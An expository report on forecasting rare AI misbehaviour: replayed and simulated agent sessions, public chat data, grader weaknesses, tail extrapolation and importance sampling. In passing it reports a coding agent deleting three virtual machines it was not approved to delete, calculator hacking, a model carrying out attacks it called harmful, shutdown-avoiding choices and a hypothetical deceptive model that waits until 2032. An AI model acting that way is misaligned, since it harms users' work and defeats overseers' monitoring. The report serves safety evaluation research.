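### Coding agents and simulated tools

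Replaying a chat requires only a new reply, but replaying a coding agent's task may require the new model to read files, run programs and contact other computers hundreds of times. The model can't do this without access to live systems, but if it has that access, the test itself could cause the damage that the developers want to forecast.

The team therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. For this experiment, they used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with Codex and GPT-5.4. This simulator had access to the original session, so it could repeat the real response when the new model made the same request. It could also run commands in an isolated environment containing a copy of the code as it stood at the time, and look up responses from other sessions. Its access to network services was read-only.

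A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this extra information, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

This shows only that the judge could not tell the two apart, and the model could still misbehave more often in one than in the other. The judge and the simulator also ran on the same model, so they may have missed the same flaws. The stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved at about the same rates in replays of its own sessions as in the originals.

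### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers do not have OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested whether such researchers could use WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, from people who received free access and agreed to publication. The team had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies in 100,000 of these conversations.

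Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. They are useful but weak, especially as, for GPT-5.4, forecasts from private data were only about as accurate as assuming no change.

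For dishonest behaviour, the graders normally read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. When they graded without it, the average error on these behaviours rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance.

A companion article by Sheahan and Carroll (2026), *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, covers five models and 19 kinds of behaviour. Replaying WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at close to the real rate, so an outside auditor could have found this behaviour. But the forecasts were imprecise, with 95% falling within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

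The forecasts were worst for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the other behaviours. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6× for all forms of dishonesty, most of which are among the six, but the forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a separate measure. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so they are a poor substitute for work with an agent.

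Researchers can also use public conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97).

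Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality rather than a tendency towards serious misbehaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI model might favour other OpenAI models. Nobody compared the ranking with how often the other companies' models misbehave in deployment.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but it has not yet produced a second test like the one for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the method as "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, says the method had changed too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with real rates, and that OpenAI will make such a comparison possible in future.

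The earlier card put GPT-5.5's harassment rate at about 56 per 100,000 replies. The later one put the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, at 8.6 per 100,000 and reported no significant difference between the two models. A real drop that large would have been easy to detect in a large sample, so most of the gap must come from changes in how OpenAI measured harassment.

OpenAI checked the replay environment for GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for dishonesty and similar behaviour. Replays with GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because an earlier version of the method underestimated that behaviour 21-fold.

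In the simulation, two changes in disallowed content were significant: sexual content rose by 40%, and bad replies about mental health fell by about 40%. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time. It did not correct for the number of comparisons, so one of the two could easily be a false alarm.

The best later evidence comes from coding agents. OpenAI replayed employees' sessions and forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. When it monitored real internal use, it found increases of similar size. In one session, the user had approved the deletion of three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others and cleared those without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work. OpenAI gives no figures for how closely the forecast and observed rates matched.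 Some of the replayed sessions also came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on an older model's traffic.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. But in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated hacking exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code much more often than Sol. Both results can be right, because employees' ordinary coding tasks probably include few that resemble a hacking exercise in which every permitted approach has failed. If so, replaying those tasks gives little evidence of how the model behaves in that situation.

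### The same graders before and after release

OpenAI supplied the models, conversations, graders and analysis, and published only overall rates. Outsiders can examine the registered forecasts, but not the conversations behind the results.

The same graders produce both the forecast and the realised rate, so if they miss a kind of harassment, they will miss it both times and the forecast will look accurate. False alarms can also hide a real change. If a grader catches every real failure but also flags one good reply in 1,000, a doubling of real failures from 10 to 20 per 100,000 replies raises the measured rate only from about 110 to 120. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts is less precise than the others. Having independent people grade a sample of replies from both the replays and deployment would be a more useful check than another comparison with the same graders.

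Graders that depend on a model's reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has lower "monitorability" than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor can infer less about Astra's behaviour from its reasoning. Serious warnings may therefore have fallen partly because the monitor misses more misbehaviour.

### Conversations that have not happened yet

The forecasts cover one reply at a time, so they would miss a model that gives in after several objections, as the Kenyan health chatbot did. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated further turns, but their estimates did not meaningfully improve, perhaps because most of the behaviours they track can appear in a single reply. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

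Old conversations also contain no requests for features that did not exist at the time. A new tool may change what people ask, and a more capable model may attract different work. Replaying the hypothetical company's old emails, for example, would have greatly underestimated the errors its program made after the phone app launched. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were not tested on such a large change, since each model in the study replaced a similar one in the same product.

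## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

OpenAI doesn't expect its replayed conversations to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Rarer behaviour can still matter, since something that happens once in a million messages will happen about 1,000 times in a billion. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* calls this "the problem of scale", because developers may test a model on only thousands of examples before releasing it.

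A clean test leaves room for many failures. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, so the result is compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. The bound holds only if the trials have the same mix of inputs as deployment.

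### Sampling the same query many times

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more from a test that found no failures. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe reply once may get a harmful one on the five-hundredth attempt. The researchers use the term "elicitation probability" for the chance that a reply to a given query shows the behaviour being tested for. They estimate it by sampling many replies. For one particular reply, they can calculate the probability directly from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. Two queries that both passed the test may have elicitation probabilities of 0.01% and 1%.

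From these probabilities, they define three measures of risk in deployment. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the *n* queries that users send. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one reply shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

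The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk can differ greatly. If each of 10,000 queries has an elicitation probability of 0.01%, the worst-query risk is also 0.01%, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

### Extending the tail

The researchers forecast the worst query in a large deployment from how quickly the highest elicitation probabilities rise as the number of queries grows. They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which is higher for riskier queries.

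They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It shows that, under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One type is the Gumbel distribution, for which the share of values above *x* is

$$1 - e^{-\varepsilon} \approx \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

when *x* is large. The logarithm of ε is a straight line in *x*. If the scores have a tail of this type, the share *S* of queries above a high score therefore satisfies ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*, where *a* is negative. A share of 1/*n* lies above the score that marks the top 1/*n* of queries, so

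$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \psi = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

The last line of the derivation printed in the paper has the opposite sign on *b*. Converting the score back to a probability gives

$$-\ln p = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}$$

Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore shrinks −ln *p* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the top 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the top 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln *p* falls by a third, and it should again fall by a third with each further tenfold increase in *n*.

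| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability of the worst query | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% | forecast |

With the printed sign, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 99%.

Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type and motivate it by analogy with scaling laws, the regular way a language model's errors fall with longer training. They suggest that taking the worst of a growing number of queries is like training for more steps. The analogy makes the straight line plausible but does not prove it, so the evidence has to come from how accurate the forecasts are.

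### Results on Claude models

For the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers randomly split each pool into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They used each test set to forecast how bad the worst query in its deployment set would be, then compared the forecast with the true value. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with their base models.

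They compared their method with a log-normal fit, which uses the mean and spread of all the scores instead of only the highest ones. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low. "Frequency" is the behaviour frequency at thresholds that few or no test queries had reached.

| Forecast | Tail method | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
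| Misuse, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For misuse, the tail method's worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An underestimate leads developers to think a model is safer than it is.

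An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must typically have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 to produce that average. Most of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average difference between the forecast and true probability was below two percentage points. A developer who wants to know whether any single query reliably breaks the model can tolerate such errors. They matter more for aggregate risk, because small probabilities add up over many queries.

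These figures also concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 replies per query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst test query. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the forecast was above 50% three quarters of the time. This experiment is closer to what a developer needs, but the deployment sets contained at most 10,000 queries, and sampling a few hundred replies can't measure very low probabilities.

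The "misaligned choices" came from 107 questions with two possible answers, one of which involved gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying the model elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt and measured the probability that Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked that answer. The forecasting error for the worst prompt rose from 0.06 to 0.19 when no test prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast would be most useful. Jones and colleagues warn that these answers may not reflect how a model responds to open-ended prompts. In the later hacking exercises, Claude Mythos 5 often acknowledged that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out, which is another reason for caution.

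The researchers also used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attack queries on a fixed budget. They chose the better model in 63% of cases, compared with 54% if they had always chosen the one that was better more often. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, they were right 79% of the time.

### Ten scores from one pool of queries

The method fits its line to only the ten highest scores, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably. If the top 0.1% in the worked example began at 0.5% instead of 1%, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 13% to about 4%. If it began at 2%, the forecast would rise to 29%. A line through ten points varies less than one through two, but chance still affects it. When Jones and colleagues averaged the misuse frequency forecasts from many random test sets, the error fell from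 0.80 to 0.38, but a developer usually has only one test set.

Forecasts improve with larger test sets. For misuse, the worst-query error was 0.68 lower with 1,000 queries than with 100. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top 10%, which may not yet behave like the extreme tail, while the ten highest of 1,000 are the top 1%.

Even a test of 1,000 queries may miss the part of the tail that matters. Suppose one query in 10,000 uses a trick that works half the time. The test has a 90% chance of including none of these, and the queries it does include may fit the line perfectly. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries would again be 13%, but a deployment of that size would include about ten queries with an elicitation probability of 50%.

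The trick in this example at least exists at the time of the test. The main assumption behind the forecasts is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the experiments guaranteed this by drawing both from one pool. Jones and colleagues did not test how the forecasts perform when this assumption is false. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new purposes for it. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the existing tests had not captured, and the company paused access to it.

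Past conversations are a reasonable source of test queries, but a collection that predicts average failure rates may not predict the worst-query risk. OpenAI's forecasts from public WildChat conversations were roughly right for failure rates spanning four orders of magnitude. However, those rates depend on the whole mix of conversations, while the worst-query risk can depend on a few people trying something unusual.

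*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a deceptive model behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Before then, a tester could not predict the failure from the model's replies, however many they sampled or however carefully they extrapolated. Hilton therefore thinks examining a model's internals is a more promising approach to this problem than looking only at its outputs.

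The forecasts may also be less reliable when deployment is much larger than the test. The deployment sets were at most about 1,000 times as large as the test sets, and far smaller than the billions of queries a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such numbers, but in the experiment on choosing between attack models, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the larger the deployment set was relative to the test set.

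Two plausible models of a distribution's tail can give very different forecasts. In *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk*, Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke (2026) analysed the costs of AI agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the estimated cost. A Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, and a version of it with a cutoff fit the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest one would typically cost about $760,000 under the first and $10,000 under the second. Elicitation probabilities can't grow without limit as costs can, but the choice of tail still affects a long-range forecast.

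### Searching for failures without losing their probability

Testers can also look for rare failures directly, for instance with a program that searches for prompts that make a model fail. But such a search doesn't show how likely the failure is in ordinary use. Importance sampling estimates that likelihood. The tester tries a suspicious kind of input more often than it occurs in ordinary use, then multiplies each failure by that kind's share of ordinary inputs divided by its share of test inputs.

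Suppose one input in a million is of this kind, and the tester makes it half of a test with 1,000 inputs. If 100 of the 500 suspicious inputs cause failures and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is

$$\frac{100}{1{,}000} \times \frac{0.000001}{0.5} = 0.0000002$$

or one in five million. A random test would need millions of inputs to find a single case. The estimate will be too low, however, if the search has overlooked another kind of input that also causes failures.

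In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a particular word would be a model's most likely output. They compared importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activity, and importance sampling gave the best results on transformers with one to four layers. Later research has used larger models, but mostly on inputs whose distribution the researchers chose. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents RARETRAP, which needs no access to a model's internals. The researchers used it on ten open-weight and two frontier models to estimate how often random prompts would make a model use extreme amounts of computing resources. The estimates apply to an artificial reference distribution of prompts, so they would carry over to deployment only if users' prompts resembled it.

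Other methods measure one query's elicitation probability with less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its own estimates as input for the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used their estimates to forecast the risk from unseen queries. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). They conclude that the forecasts can model the risk of unseen queries, but this was an easy case because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and, with 25 paraphrases of each request, nearly every request probably appeared in both.

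Another approach is to make failures more common, then extrapolate back to the tested model. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (2026) mixes the outputs of the tested model with those of a second model that misbehaves more readily, and measures the failure rate at several proportions. If the rate is 10% with four fifths of the second model, 1% with three fifths and 0.1% with two fifths, extending the trend gives a rate of one in 100,000 for the tested model alone. On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, the method needed a thirtieth as many sampled replies as ordinary testing. But the trend has only been observed empirically. In the online discussion of the method, a reader points out that a model may have two ways of insulting someone, and that mixing may make only one of them more common. The extrapolation would then miss the other.

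*SCARCE* (2026) comes closer to a forecast for a whole service, using simulated attacks of up to 20 turns on Llama 3.1 8B. It estimates the failure rate across all users by multiplying the attackers' success rate by the share of users who are attackers, assuming that everyone else contributes almost nothing. If the real share of attackers is ten times the assumed one, the forecast will be ten times too low. The same safety model, Llama Guard, classified which attacks had succeeded and supplied the numerical representations used for the estimates, so its weaknesses could affect both the classifications and the representations.

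OpenAI's LASER (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) is meant to find useful cases for safety evaluation. OpenAI says it combines reasoning models with logistic classifiers, which are simple and need little compute. OpenAI describes the benefit as efficiency, which is different from accurately estimating how common a failure is.

Suppose 10 million conversations contain 1,000 failures, and a classifier places 800 of them among the 100,000 conversations it ranks as most suspicious. A random sample of 10,000 from this group would contain about 80 failures, compared with about one in a sample of the same size from all 10 million. The tester could then estimate the number of failures in this group quite well. The other 200 failures are scattered among the remaining 9.9 million conversations, and a random sample of 10,000 from these would probably contain none. By the 3/*n*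 rule, finding none would still be compatible with almost 3,000 failures among those 9.9 million.
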